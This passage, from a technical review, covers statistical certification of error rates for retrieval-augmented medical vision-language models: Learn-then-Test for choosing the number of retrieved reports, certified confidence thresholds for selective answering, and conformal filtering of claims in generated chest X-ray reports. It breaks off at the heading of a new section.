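The graph suits this problem because the hospital can start from a plausible middle value and move outwards in both directions. Statisticians developed such graphs for clinical trials, which often test several doses or outcomes.

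A good testing order can make it possible to certify a policy when none would be certified otherwise. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) tested policies for deciding when a language model should answer, in 300 trials with different calibration samples. At the main error target, Bonferroni never certified a policy. Two orders based on data that shared no problems with the calibration set certified a policy in 23 and 22 trials, respectively, which is only about 7% of the trials for each order. At a stricter target of 0.5%, no order certified any policy.

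The shape of the error curve may also differ between tasks. In February 2024, before RULE appeared, *C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) applied the same kind of test to retrieval for text-only models. The experiments used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on four text-generation datasets, with the number of retrieved examples as one of three settings. The bound on the risk fell as the number of examples grew, so testing from the largest number down would have been a sensible order. *C-RAG* also proves that retrieval lowers the bound with high probability, but only for a simplified one-layer model and a retriever that meets certain quality conditions. The proof does not apply to LLaVA-Med-1.5, which lost accuracy on MIMIC-CXR when it received retrieved reports.

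### How many labelled answers a strict limit needs

A tolerance of 20% is lenient for medical use. A stricter one needs many more labelled answers, especially if the model's error rate is only slightly below the limit. The table shows how many are needed to certify α = 0.05 with δ = 0.10. It assumes that answers are independent, which may not hold when several questions are about the same image.

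| Test | 3% observed error | 4% observed error |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate, first Hoeffding–Bentkus bound alone | 470 | 2,040 |
| Five candidates with Bonferroni, same bound | 800 | 3,470 |
| One candidate, exact binomial | 240 | 860 |

Halving the margin between the observed error and the limit roughly quadruples the number of answers the test needs. Testing five candidates instead of one raises that number by only 70%, and using the exact binomial test roughly halves it.

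These numbers are also too low for planning a study, because they assume the observed error rate is known in advance. A model with a true error rate of 3% will have an observed rate above 3% in nearly half of all samples, so a hospital that collected just enough answers to certify a model with an observed rate of 3% would have only about an even chance of certifying this one.

The test selects a value of $k$ without changing the model, so it can reliably certify only limits above the risk at the best candidate, however large the sample. RULE's best accuracy on any dataset, after preference tuning, was 87.84%, an error rate of about 12%. A limit of 5% would therefore be too low to certify reliably at any sample size.

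The test may also return nothing when a safe value does exist. Angelopoulos and colleagues simulated 5,000 cases with 1,000 candidate settings and a V-shaped risk that dipped below the limit in the middle. With a limit of 10%, Bonferroni accepted no setting. Testing 1,000 settings is extreme, but a hospital should decide in advance what to do if nothing passes. *When to Forget* (2026), which applies a fixed-sequence test to AI agents that delete old material from their working context, specifies beforehand that the agent keeps everything if no deletion policy passes. Medical question answering has no harmless default like this, because the model still makes mistakes with retrieval turned off ($k$ = 0). It would make more sense to include $k$ = 0 among the candidates and leave the questions to a radiologist if nothing passes.

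### What RULE proves and what it reports

Xia and colleagues state the guarantee as their Proposition 1. For calibration data that are independent and identically distributed, and a non-empty accepted set, they write

$$P\Big(\sup_{k \in \hat\Lambda} \mathrm{FR}(k) \le \alpha\Big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

where FR stands for factuality risk. This looks like the theorem in *Learn then Test*, but the two define risk differently. Xia and colleagues define FR($k$) as one minus the share of correct answers, and their proof writes it out as an average over the $N$ cases in the dataset. That is the observed error rate. The original theorem concerns the expected error rate on future cases.

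As printed, the proposition is true but gives no guarantee about future patients. A candidate with an observed error at or above α always has a p-value of 1, so the procedure never accepts it, and every accepted value is certain to have an observed error below α. The method itself is sound, but the paper's definition of the risk is flawed. If FR($k$) is defined as the expected error and the sample average is used only to estimate it, the theorem of Angelopoulos and colleagues applies directly.

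The proposition calls the data a training dataset, but the guarantee needs cases that the model and the retriever have not trained on, since they would make fewer errors on cases they had already seen. Xia and colleagues write that in practice they used validation sets. The proposition also assumes that the accepted set is not empty. If this means "given that something passes, it is safe with probability 1 − δ", the claim is false, because when all candidates are unsafe, anything that passes is unsafe. *Learn then Test* avoids the problem by counting an empty set as a success.

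The larger problem is that readers cannot tell what RULE certified, because the paper gives no values for α or δ, no list of candidates and no accepted set. It also doesn't make clear which correction the researchers used. The introduction names fixed-sequence testing but gives no order, while the method section allows any valid correction and gives Bonferroni as an example. The worked example shows that the choice of correction alone can determine whether a value passes.

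Xia and colleagues write that they calibrated $k$ on each dataset's validation set "to minimize factuality risk" and then used the result on the test set. This is compatible with Learn-then-Test because, for a given $n$, the candidate with the lowest observed error also has the smallest p-value, so it passes the Bonferroni-corrected test if any candidate does. But the guarantee comes from passing the test at a stated α and δ. If the researchers only chose the candidate with the lowest error, they did ordinary tuning, with the optimistic bias described at the start of this section. The accuracy that RULE reports on separate test questions doesn't have that bias, but it is an estimate without a bound.

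A later reader who has the validation error, the number of questions and the list of candidates could repair part of this by fixing δ at a conventional value such as 0.10 and computing the upper bounds described above. *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (Hartog and Lei, 2026) shows that tests based on e-values also allow δ to be chosen after seeing which value gives the most pleasing result, which tests based on p-values do not in general allow. An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Large values are evidence against the hypothesis, and the test accepts a single candidate when its e-value reaches $1/\delta$.

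This flexibility makes the test less powerful. For 15% observed error in 500 answers, an e-value that Farzaneh and Simeone derive from Hoeffding's inequality is at most 12.2. That exceeds the threshold of 10 for one candidate at δ = 0.10. With five candidates and a Bonferroni correction, the e-value would have to reach 50, while the p-value for the same data easily passes the corrected test. Stating δ in advance is simpler and sacrifices no power.

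Other work shows that fuller reporting is practical. Kang and colleagues report δ = 0.1, use the Bonferroni correction, and plot which settings pass at a given tolerance and their error on fresh samples. *When to Forget* fixes its thresholds, its tolerances and the order of its candidates before calibration. It limits two kinds of failure to 20% each, with a 5% chance that the certificate is wrong.

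A hospital might also want to limit both the overall error rate and the share of answers that retrieval makes wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that it can test both limits by computing a p-value for each and using the larger one. A candidate that breaks either limit then passes no more often than the test allows, and the hospital does not have to split δ between the limits. *When to Forget* splits its 5% in two, which is valid but stricter than necessary.

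### Choosing k separately for each image

RULE uses one value of $k$ for a whole dataset. In MMed-RAG, Xia and colleagues criticise this approach, including their own earlier use of it, because the similarity scores of the retrieved reports vary from image to image. One scan may have ten close matches in the archive and another only two, so a fixed $k$ fills the second scan's prompt with poor matches.

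Their alternative looks for a sudden drop in similarity. The retriever first returns the top $k$ reports with scores $S_1 \ge S_2 \ge \dots$, and the system then computes

$$u_i = \log\frac{S_i}{S_{i+1}}$$

for each neighbouring pair. At the first $i$ where $u_i$ exceeds a threshold γ, it keeps reports 1 to $i$ and discards the rest. Suppose the scores are 0.42, 0.41, 0.40 and 0.31. The first two values of $u_i$ are about 0.02 and the third is 0.25, so with γ = 0.2 the system keeps three reports. The idea comes from the gap statistic, a method for deciding how many clusters a dataset contains.

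Xia and colleagues measured the effect of adding this step to their retriever before any preference tuning. The score for yes/no questions rose modestly on both datasets, from 77.12 to 79.56 on IU-Xray and from 72.69 to 75.74 on Harvard-FairVLMed. The scores appear to be averages of accuracy, F1 and AUROC, since averaging those measures for the untuned model on IU-Xray gives 68.99, the baseline score in the comparison.

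The rule assumes that reports stop being useful where similarity falls. Idoko and colleagues found that closer matches did not prevent false findings, which gives some reason to doubt this, although they used a different retriever. A sharp drop within one patient's list might still be more informative than the level of the scores, but they did not test that. The rule also cannot detect when all the reports are equally similar and equally wrong, because the scores then show no drop.

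Unlike Learn-then-Test, the truncation rule does not bound the error rate. Xia and colleagues tuned their settings by grid search with cross-validation, which selects for good average performance. But Learn-then-Test can also certify a system that adapts to each image, because it works with any setting. A hospital could list several values of γ, run the whole system with each on its calibration set, and test the resulting error rates exactly as it would test values of $k$. The certified bound would then apply to the adaptive system's average error, even though the number of reports differs between patients.

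The test could also cover combinations of γ and the initial $k$, but five values of each already make 25 combinations, which lowers the Bonferroni limit to 0.004 when δ = 0.10. An observed error of 15% on 500 questions would then fail with the p-value that RULE uses (0.0065) but pass with the exact binomial p-value (0.0024).

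## Answering only when confidence passes a certified threshold

A hospital that certifies a value of $k$ still gets an answer to every question, including those the model is likely to get wrong, and its error rate cannot fall below the rate at the best $k$. Selective answering can reduce the error rate further by letting the system skip questions. The system computes a confidence score for each answer, accepts the answer if the score reaches a threshold, and otherwise passes the question to a radiologist. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) describes a mammography example in which a model handles the high-confidence cases and radiologists read the rest.

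Let $c$ be the confidence score and $t$ the threshold. Two numbers describe the result:

$$\text{coverage}(t) = P(c \ge t), \qquad R(t) = P(\text{wrong} \mid c \ge t)$$

Coverage is the share of answers the system accepts at threshold $t$, and the selective risk $R(t)$ is the error rate among them. A higher threshold usually lowers both, so the hospital looks for the lowest threshold whose selective risk it can certify to be at most α. The coverage at that threshold is the certified coverage.

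### How much a system must refuse

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives an upper limit on coverage that holds for any confidence score. Suppose the model gets a share $\mu$ of all questions wrong and the system accepts a share $p$ of its answers. Wrong answers among the accepted ones make up at most $\alpha p$ of the total, and wrong answers among the refused ones at most $1 - p$. So $\mu \le \alpha p + (1 - p)$, which gives

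$$p \le \frac{1 - \mu}{1 - \alpha}$$

With a perfect confidence score, a system with RULE's best accuracy of 87.84% could meet a 5% limit while answering 92.5% of the questions. Real scores give some wrong answers high confidence, so the system has to withhold many right answers too.

The certificate does not cover what happens to questions the model declines to answer. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a finding by Jabbour and colleagues (2025) that clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses than clinicians who had no model.

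### Certifying the threshold

*Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) reports the most detailed test of certified thresholds on medical images. It uses Learn-then-Test, as RULE does for $k$, but applies it to 100 candidate thresholds spread over the confidence scores in the calibration set. It tests whether the selective risk at each threshold exceeds α, with δ = 0.05 and a Bonferroni correction, and keeps the lowest threshold that passes.

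Only the accepted calibration answers count as evidence for a threshold, so strict error limits require many calibration answers. With these settings and a single model, even a threshold that lets through no errors needs 39 accepted answers to pass at a tolerance of 20%, 82 at 10% and 168 at 5%. The exact binomial test would need about a tenth fewer.

Choosing a threshold without the test is risky. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues used the lowest threshold with an observed error of at most 20%, the error on new questions exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 cases. With certified thresholds, the error exceeded 20% in one of 210 cases, where it was 20.3%. They also tried accepting every answer with a confidence of at least 0.8, which requires no labels. For the two trained scores they tested this way, the error exceeded 20% in 12 of the 28 combinations of model, score and dataset that accepted any answers,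 and it reached 72.3% in one.

### Why good ranking and calibration are not enough

Researchers usually judge confidence scores by AUROC or calibration error, but neither determines certified coverage. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, and calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

Two confidence scores with the same AUROC can let a hospital accept very different numbers of answers. Suppose a model answers 60 of 120 questions correctly. Score A ranks 20 correct answers at the top and orders the rest at random. Score B ranks 20 wrong answers at the bottom and orders the rest at random. Both have an AUROC of 0.67. If the hospital allows an expected error rate of up to 20%, it can accept about 30 answers with score A. It can accept none with score B, because the expected error rate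 is at least 40% at every threshold.

Calibration error can be even more misleading. A score that gives every answer 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated for this model but cannot separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Nine confidence scores on three sets of questions

Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested five general-purpose open-weight models without retrieval on three collections: SLAKE (2,094 questions on CT, MRI and X-ray images), GMAI-MMBench (21,748 multiple-choice questions from many specialties) and PATH-VQA (6,111 questions on pathology images). They used half of each collection for calibration and half for testing. On average, the models answered 60.9% of the SLAKE questions correctly, but only 47.2% of those from GMAI-MMBench and 39.5% of those from PATH-VQA. GPT-5-mini marked the answers. It agreed with a human annotator on 96.5% of a sample of free-text answers, but the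 annotator was not a clinician.

Two of the nine confidence scores use the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and three come from prompting the model again. The other four are probes, small networks that use the model's internal states to predict whether its answer is right. The researchers trained the probes on 20,000 questions about everyday pictures, since a hospital without medical labels would have to use probes trained elsewhere. The table shows the results for all five models together at a tolerance of 20%.

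| Confidence score | Based on | AUROC, SLAKE | Calibration error, SLAKE (%) | Certified coverage, SLAKE (%) | Certified coverage, GMAI-MMBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token log-likelihood | Probability of the tokens in the answer | 0.659 | – | 11.5 | 7.1 |
| Token entropy | Spread of the probabilities at each token | 0.658 | – | 11.5 | 7.1 |
| P(True) | Probability of "yes" when asked if the answer is correct | 0.646 | 24.0 | 9.9 | 0 |
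| Self-Probing | The model's own rating from 0 to 100 | 0.632 | 30.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt Ensemble | Average confidence over paraphrased questions | 0.634 | 15.0 | 3.6 | 0 |
| SAPLMA | Probe on one internal state | 0.628 | 12.9 | 0 | 0 |
| InternalInspector | Probe on several internal states | 0.681 | 3.1 | 7.6 | 0 |
| CCPS | Probe on how internal states react to small changes | 0.543 | 17.7 | 0 | 0 |
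| BICR | Probe trained on real and blank images | 0.695 | 20.3 | 6.0 | 2.1 |

No score certified anything on PATH-VQA. BICR had the best AUROC on SLAKE and InternalInspector had the lowest calibration error, but the simple token scores certified more than either.

These pooled figures understate what one hospital could achieve, because they apply a single threshold to five models of very different accuracy. The next table shows each model's results on SLAKE, again at 20%. The upper limit comes from Kotte's formula. The "threshold only" column shows the best of four scores, each certified on all 1,047 calibration questions. The last column shows BICR after retraining on local labels.

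| Model | Accuracy (%) | Upper limit on coverage (%) | Threshold only (%) | Retrained BICR, 1,000 labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 72.3 | 90.4 | 47.8 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.4 | 85.5 | 54.6 | 64.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 64.6 | 80.8 | 50.7 | 52.3 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 51.8 | 64.8 | 5.0 | 12.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 47.5 | 59.4 | 0 | 0 |

With the three most accurate models, a hospital could accept about half of the answers without retraining. These figures are slightly optimistic because a hospital that compared four scores and kept the best would have to divide δ among them. On GMAI-MMBench, the best single-model result without retraining was 26.0%, and on PATH-VQA it was zero.

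Thresholds mostly failed to pass at stricter error limits. At 10%, no pooled threshold passed in the main experiments, though two single models reached more than 20% coverage on SLAKE (26.9% for InternVL3.5-14B after retraining and 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B without it). At 5%, no threshold passed for any model, score or dataset. To pass at 5% on SLAKE, the 168 most confident of the 1,047 calibration answers would have to be free of errors, or a larger group would have to be nearly free of them. Everyday pictures pose a similar problem. Khanmohammadi and colleagues note that the system in *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) had to withhold over 80% of its claims about which objects a picture contains to keep errors below 5%.

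On SLAKE, the accepted answers also tend to concern less serious matters. Khanmohammadi and colleagues sorted question types into three levels of potential harm, which clinicians did not check. The highest level made up 14.9% of all answers but only 5.3% of those that BICR would accept with the best possible threshold at 20%. This fits the models' accuracy, which fell from 79.3% at the lowest level to 43.3% at the highest. On GMAI-MMBench, accuracy rose with the level of potential harm, so the pattern depends on the dataset.

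### Counting answers, questions or images

All five models answered each SLAKE question, and several of them tend to get the same hard questions wrong. Five wrong answers to one question are therefore weaker evidence than wrong answers to five different questions. The pooled certificate for BICR covered 26.9% of answers when Khanmohammadi and colleagues treated all answers as independent, but 6.0% when the unit was the question.

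The larger acceptance rate, 26.9% of answers, is invalid. Pooled risk is the error rate among a question's accepted answers, averaged over questions. On the test half, the threshold that gave the 26.9% rate had a risk of 20.9%, above the limit, while the question-level threshold had a risk of 9.1%.

A hospital that uses one model avoids this problem but still has several questions about each image. SLAKE's 2,094 questions concern only 180 images, and every test image also appears in the calibration half. The certificates above therefore apply to new questions about the same images, but a hospital needs them for new patients. When the unit is the image rather than the question, SLAKE's pooled certificates all disappear for scores used without retraining, while retrained BICR still certifies 30.6%.

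### Spending labels on the threshold or on the probe

A hospital with 1,000 labelled questions can use them all to certify a threshold for an existing score, or it can retrain the probe on half and use the other half to certify a threshold. On SLAKE at 20%, retraining raised BICR's pooled coverage from 6.8% to 37.6% and InternalInspector's from 7.7% to 18.4%. The best score without retraining reached 11.3%. With 2,500 labels, retrained BICR reached a certified coverage of 9.3% on GMAI-MMBench, compared with 5.0% for the best method without retraining. On PATH-VQA it reached 11.4%, and no method without retraining certified any coverage.

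The pooled increase from 6.8% to 37.6% exaggerates the benefit for a hospital with one model. Averaging BICR's separate results for the five models gives coverage of 25.4% before retraining and 39.9% after. Part of the pooled gain probably comes from putting the five models' scores on a common scale. Rescaling each model's old scores, without changing the order of its answers, raised pooled coverage to 15.0%.

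When labels are few and the existing score already works well, it is better to use them to certify the threshold than to retrain the score. With 500 SLAKE labels, Qwen3-VL-8B reached 48.7% coverage with the original BICR but only 5.1% after retraining. Halving the number of labels left for certification makes the test much harder to pass. At a threshold that accepts half the answers, 500 labels give 250 accepted answers, and the test allows at most 28 errors among them (11.2%). With 250 labels, it allows at most nine errors among 125 accepted answers (7.2%). Retraining has to improve the score enough to offset this stricter limit.

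With 1,000 labels, retraining gave higher coverage in six of ten combinations of model and probe on SLAKE, and the threshold alone did in two. With 500 labels, using a quarter of them for retraining certified 14.5% of pooled answers on average and succeeded in four of five random draws, while using half certified 9.8% and succeeded in two. A hospital can try both approaches on the same labels, but it should divide δ between them if it plans to keep the better result.

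Using the same labels to adapt the model and to set the confidence threshold would break the guarantee. Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues (2025), in *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models*, found that doing so pushed image classifiers' error rates above the target. They solved this by refitting a simple classifier for every possible label of each new image, so the same labels can serve both purposes. The method needs a short, fixed list of possible labels and returns a subset of them, so it does not directly apply to accepting or refusing free-text answers.

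A weaker guarantee can also reduce the number of labels needed. In *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, Bai and Jin (2026) limit the average risk among accepted cases, averaging also over possible calibration sets. They applied the method to whole chest X-ray reports from MIMIC-CXR, without retrieval. With 100 calibration reports, the average risk stayed at or below its target. In simulations, the method accepted far more cases than thresholds based on Hoeffding-type bounds, though they did not compare it with the sharper binomial test. But because the guarantee has no δ, it does not limit how often an unlucky calibration set would leave a hospital with a risk well above the target.

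### Whether confidence reflects use of the image

A probe can learn which kinds of question a model usually gets right without learning anything about the scan. To check for this, Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained a classifier on only the question's text and category. Its AUROC on SLAKE was 0.786, higher than the original BICR's 0.695, and it certified 13.3% of answers. Adding the original BICR score raised this to 29.2%, still below the retrained probe's 37.6%. On the other two datasets, the combination certified almost nothing. Retraining therefore teaches the probe something beyond question types, but any claim of better confidence estimates needs a comparison with a question-only classifier.

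The models themselves use the images. When the researchers replaced each image with a black one, the models wrongly answered 60.9% of the questions they had previously answered correctly, and 82.4% of the open-ended ones. On GMAI-MMBench, accuracy with a black image was 26.0%, close to the 23.8% expected from guessing.

The confidence scores were much less sensitive to whether a particular answer depended on the image. For 5,000 GMAI-MMBench questions, the researchers replaced the scan with three unrelated everyday pictures and picked out the answers that never changed. These answers were 1.71 percentage points less accurate than the rest, so confidence in them should have been slightly lower. Only P(True) gave them significantly lower confidence, by 1.36 points. None of the probes did, before or after retraining, even though BICR's training contrasts real images with blank ones.

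### Adding retrieved reports

No study appears to have certified a confidence threshold for a medical vision-language model that uses retrieved reports. Results from other fields suggest that confidence scores may stop working when retrieval is added. In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) found that existing scores for text models do not reliably indicate correctness once the prompt contains retrieved documents.

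The closest study with images, *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Binz, Soudani and Hasibi, 2026), used encyclopedic questions about pictures. Its method computes the probability of the same answer with and without the image and with and without the retrieved text, and a small trained model combines the results into a score. The average AUROC was 0.880, compared with 0.843 for a trained score that used only the full input. The study did not certify a threshold. The models were right on only 13.7% of questions, so even with a perfect score they could have answered no more than about 17% of questions while keeping the share of wrong answers to 20%.

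Binz and colleagues also tested a score that treats an answer as reliable if blacking out the image changes the model's output a lot. Its average AUROC was 0.369, worse than guessing, probably because many correct answers came from the retrieved article and barely depended on the image. In radiology, the retrieved reports describe other patients, so an answer that barely depends on the image is more suspect, and the result may not hold there.

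Some scores could even favour over-reliance on retrieved evidence. *Private Anytime Selective-Risk Certification for Federated Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sets out a certification procedure for language models in which the score measures how much the retrieved evidence raises the probability of the answer. But a misleading report also raises the probability, and so the score, of the wrong answer it supports. The system in *Grounded Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Drafting of Radiology Impressions Using Case-Based Similarity Search* (2026) instead refuses to draft a report when the stored cases are not similar enough to the patient's, but Idoko and colleagues found that closer matches did not make false findings less likely.

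To certify a threshold for a system like RULE, a hospital would need to run it on the calibration questions with the retriever, archive, $k$ and prompt it intends to use, and compute confidence with the reports in the prompt. It should also record each answer and its confidence without the reports, to see whether the answers that retrieval spoiled, by turning them from right to wrong, get high confidence. On IU-Xray, retrieval spoiled about 10.8% of all answers. If a threshold accepted half of all answers, including every spoiled one, the spoiled answers alone would make the error rate among accepted answers 21.6%. If the threshold rejected all the spoiled answers, they would only lower coverage. Overall accuracy would be the same in both cases, so the hospital should compare certified coverage with and without retrieval at the same tolerance.

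The unit of analysis should be the image, or the patient if patients have several scans. RULE retrieves the same reports for every question about a scan, so one misleading report can make several answers wrong.

The hospital could also choose $k$ and the threshold together by testing every pair. Five values of $k$ and 100 thresholds make 500 candidates. If answers are independent and the tolerance is 20%, a candidate with no errors would then need at least 46 accepted answers to pass after the Bonferroni correction, only seven more than the 39 needed before.

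## Removing unsupported claims from generated reports

A certified threshold accepts or refuses a whole answer. This works for yes/no questions, but a drafted report may contain eight correct claims and one false one, and refusing the report would also discard the eight correct ones. Claim filtering removes the claims with low confidence scores and keeps the rest. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed it for text-only language models in 2024. Li, Yan and colleagues extended it to images with a system called ConfLVLM, described in *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025).

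### How claim filtering works

The method needs calibration drafts, which are reports the model wrote for patients whose images a radiologist has also reported on. It has five steps:

1. A language model splits each calibration draft into claims.
2. A scoring function gives each claim a confidence score, such as the similarity between the claim and the image.
3. A labeller compares the claims with the radiologist's report and gives each false one a loss. For each draft, the hospital then finds the lowest threshold at which the remaining claims have a total loss of at most λ, the tolerated loss.
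4. The hospital sorts these thresholds and picks one near the top, at a position that depends on α.
5. For a new patient, the system splits the draft, removes every claim whose score does not exceed the chosen threshold, and merges the rest into a report.

Let $C_i$ be the claims in calibration draft $i$, $r(c)$ the score of claim $c$, and $L$ the total loss of a set of claims. The draft's own threshold $s_i$ and the final threshold $\hat\tau$ are

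$$s_i = \inf\{\tau : L(\{c \in C_i : r(c) > \tau\}) \le \lambda\}, \qquad \hat\tau = s_{(m)}, \quad m = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where $s_{(m)}$ is the $m$-th smallest of the $n$ thresholds. Here α is the highest share of filtered reports that may have a loss above λ.

ConfLVLM gives a loss of 3 to a claim that contradicts the radiologist's report, 2 to an implausible addition and 1 to a plausible one. Suppose a calibration draft contains these claims:

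| Claim | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The heart size is normal. | 0.81 | 0 |
| There is no pneumothorax. | 0.74 | 0 |
| There is a small left pleural effusion. | 0.62 | 3 |
| The lungs are clear. | 0.55 | 0 |
| There is mild scoliosis. | 0.40 | 1 |

If λ = 0, no false claim may remain, so this draft's threshold is 0.62. Filtering at this threshold also removes the correct claim that the lungs are clear. If λ = 3, the threshold is 0.40, and the false claim of an effusion stays in the report.

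Suppose nine calibration drafts have the thresholds 0, 0.21, 0.35, 0.44, 0.50, 0.58, 0.62, 0.70 and 0.78 for λ = 0. With α = 0.20, $m$ is 8 and the final threshold is 0.70. A new draft whose claims score 0.85, 0.73, 0.66 and 0.41 would keep the first two. With α = 0.10, the threshold rises to 0.78 and only the first claim stays. With α = 0.05, $m$ would be 10, but there are only nine thresholds, so the system has to remove every claim. A 5% limit needs at least 19 calibration drafts.

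The new draft also has a threshold, but it is unknown. If the drafts are exchangeable, this threshold is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so it is at or below the eighth of the nine calibration thresholds with probability at least 8/10. In that case, filtering at 0.70 removes at least as many claims from the new draft as necessary, and removing more cannot increase the total loss.

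The guarantee holds for any scoring function, but a poor one gives some false claims high scores, which raises the threshold and removes more true claims.

### Three kinds of guarantee

Papers on claim filtering offer guarantees that sound alike but differ in meaning:

| Guarantee | In symbols | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable report | $P(L \le \lambda) \ge 1-\alpha$ | The chance that a filtered report has too large a loss |
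| Expected share | $E[\text{share of false claims}] \le \alpha$ | The average share of false claims in a filtered report |
| High-probability bound | $P(R(\hat\tau) \le \alpha) \ge 1-\delta$ | The chance that the calibration set leads to a threshold whose risk $R$ exceeds α |

ConfLVLM guarantees an acceptable report. With λ = 0, an acceptable report has no false claims, so the guarantee is much stricter than a limit on the expected share of false claims. Suppose ten reports contain ten claims each, and one claim in every report is false. The average share of false claims is 10%, but no report is free of errors. If all ten false claims were in one report, the average would still be 10%, but the other nine reports would be correct.

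The high-probability bound accounts for the risk of drawing an unrepresentative calibration set, as Learn-then-Test does for the number of retrieved reports. The other two guarantees average over possible calibration sets, so a particular hospital, which has only one, may do worse. With 400 calibration drafts and α = 0.10, the true chance of an acceptable report is typically within about 1.5 percentage points of 90%. With 30 drafts, the typical deviation is about five points, and roughly 4% of calibration sets would leave the chance below 80%.

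*Conformal Alignment* (2024) applies a related guarantee to whole chest X-ray reports from MIMIC-CXR. It limits the expected share of approved reports that fail to match the radiologist's. Two reports match if they agree on at least 12 of 14 labels, so a report can be wrong about two conditions and still count as a match. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026) points out that any conformal guarantee depends on the chosen definition of an acceptable report.

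### ConfLVLM on chest X-rays

Li and colleagues tested ConfLVLM on 500 MIMIC-CXR images, each from a different patient, which avoids the problem of having several questions about one scan. They used three medical models: LLaVA-Med-1.5, CvT2DistilGPT2 and Microsoft's MAIRA-2. GPT-4o labelled the claims by comparing them with the radiologist's report, and BiomedCLIP scored them by their similarity to the image.

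The share of acceptable reports closely followed the target for all three models. For MAIRA-2, the filter kept more claims when it scored them with BiomedCLIP than with the model's own token probabilities. MAIRA-2's unfiltered reports had a median loss of 7, so a strict filter often removed every claim. With α = 0.10, raising the tolerated loss from 0 to 3 cut the share of empty reports by more than half. But a loss of 3 still allows one direct contradiction of the radiologist, such as an effusion that the patient does not have.

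Two human annotators checked GPT-4o's labels, but only for descriptions of everyday pictures. Labeling was easier for the X-rays, since GPT-4o could compare each claim with the radiologist's report. It counted a claim as false if that report did not support it, even if the claim was plausible.

The figure that Li and colleagues emphasise most also concerns everyday pictures. In the abstract, they write that filtering reduced the error rate of LLaVA-1.5's claims from 87.8% to 10.0%. In the results, however, 87.8% is the share of responses with at least one error, which the detailed scores confirm. The error rate per claim was much lower, at about a third, judging from the scores for removing claims at random.

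At this setting, ConfLVLM removed 95.3% of the false claims. Li and colleagues compare this with removing 10% of the claims at random, which catches about 10% of the false ones. This comparison overstates ConfLVLM's advantage, because their figures imply that the filter removed roughly nine tenths of all claims, and removing that many at random would also have caught about nine tenths of the false ones. Only about a third of the claims ConfLVLM removed were false.

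### Better scores for claims

A filter can keep more true claims if its score separates them better from false ones. Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026), in *IntroConformal*, published in September, take the score from the model that wrote the text. They propose two versions:

- Layer stability compares each token's internal vectors in the model's last four layers with those in the eight layers before. Earlier work had linked false statements to larger shifts in the final layers.
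- Verification probability comes from showing the model the image and one claim and asking whether the claim is true. The score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

IntroConformal bounds the expected share of false claims with high probability. This share can rise when the filter removes a true claim. For example, if one of four claims is false, removing a true claim raises the share from 25% to 33%. The proof for ConfLVLM requires that the loss never rise when claims are removed, so Atabuzzaman and colleagues use Learn-then-Test instead.

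Correcting for many candidate thresholds loosens the bound substantially. With 400 calibration images there can be 20,000 candidates, because every claim's score is one. Testing each threshold at α = 0.10 and δ = 0.10 gives a joint bound of 17.0% rather than 10%. A fixed list of 100 thresholds would lower the bound to 13.9% and fit the theory better, because Learn-then-Test assumes a list that does not depend on the calibration data. The test uses the simple Hoeffding formula, the weakest of the four p-values compared earlier, so a sharper test could tighten the bound further.

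The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5 on everyday pictures, with AUROC measuring how well each score separates true claims from false ones.

| Score | AUROC | Responses left empty |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the image (ConfLVLM with CLIP) | 0.631 | 57% |
| Token probability | 0.611 | 74% |
| Layer stability | 0.556 | 64% |
| Verification probability | 0.819 | 25% |

The fall from 57% to 25% is not quite a fair comparison, because the ConfLVLM figures match those that Li and colleagues reported under a stricter guarantee, that 90% of responses contain no false claim. IntroConformal does not guarantee this, but 91% of responses filtered by verification probability also contained no false claim, compared with 90% for ConfLVLM, so the improvement is probably real.

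Verification probability did not always leave fewer responses empty than ConfLVLM. On pictures of bird species, car models and dog breeds, it left 78% of LLaVA-1.5's responses empty, compared with 61%. With Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model, it left no descriptions of everyday pictures empty.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues tested no medical images, and there are reasons to doubt that the advantage would carry over. P(True), which prompts the model with almost the same question, did slightly worse than simple token scores when Khanmohammadi and colleagues ranked medical answers from SLAKE. Some radiology report models may not be able to judge their own claims at all. In *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) considered self-evaluation unworkable for the report models of that time.

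Wang and colleagues instead have the model write several more reports about the same image. They score the uncertainty of each sentence in the original draft by extracting its anatomical terms and findings and counting how often these are missing from the other reports. On MIMIC-CXR, the most uncertain sentence was also the least accurate in 82.9% of reports. Rejecting the most uncertain 20% of reports raised factuality scores by 10%. The method itself provides no statistical guarantee, but a hospital could use its score in a claim filter.

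Retrieval could make this score less reliable. If every new report uses the same retrieved reports, the model may copy the same false finding each time, and the finding will look consistent.

### What happens when the system uses retrieval

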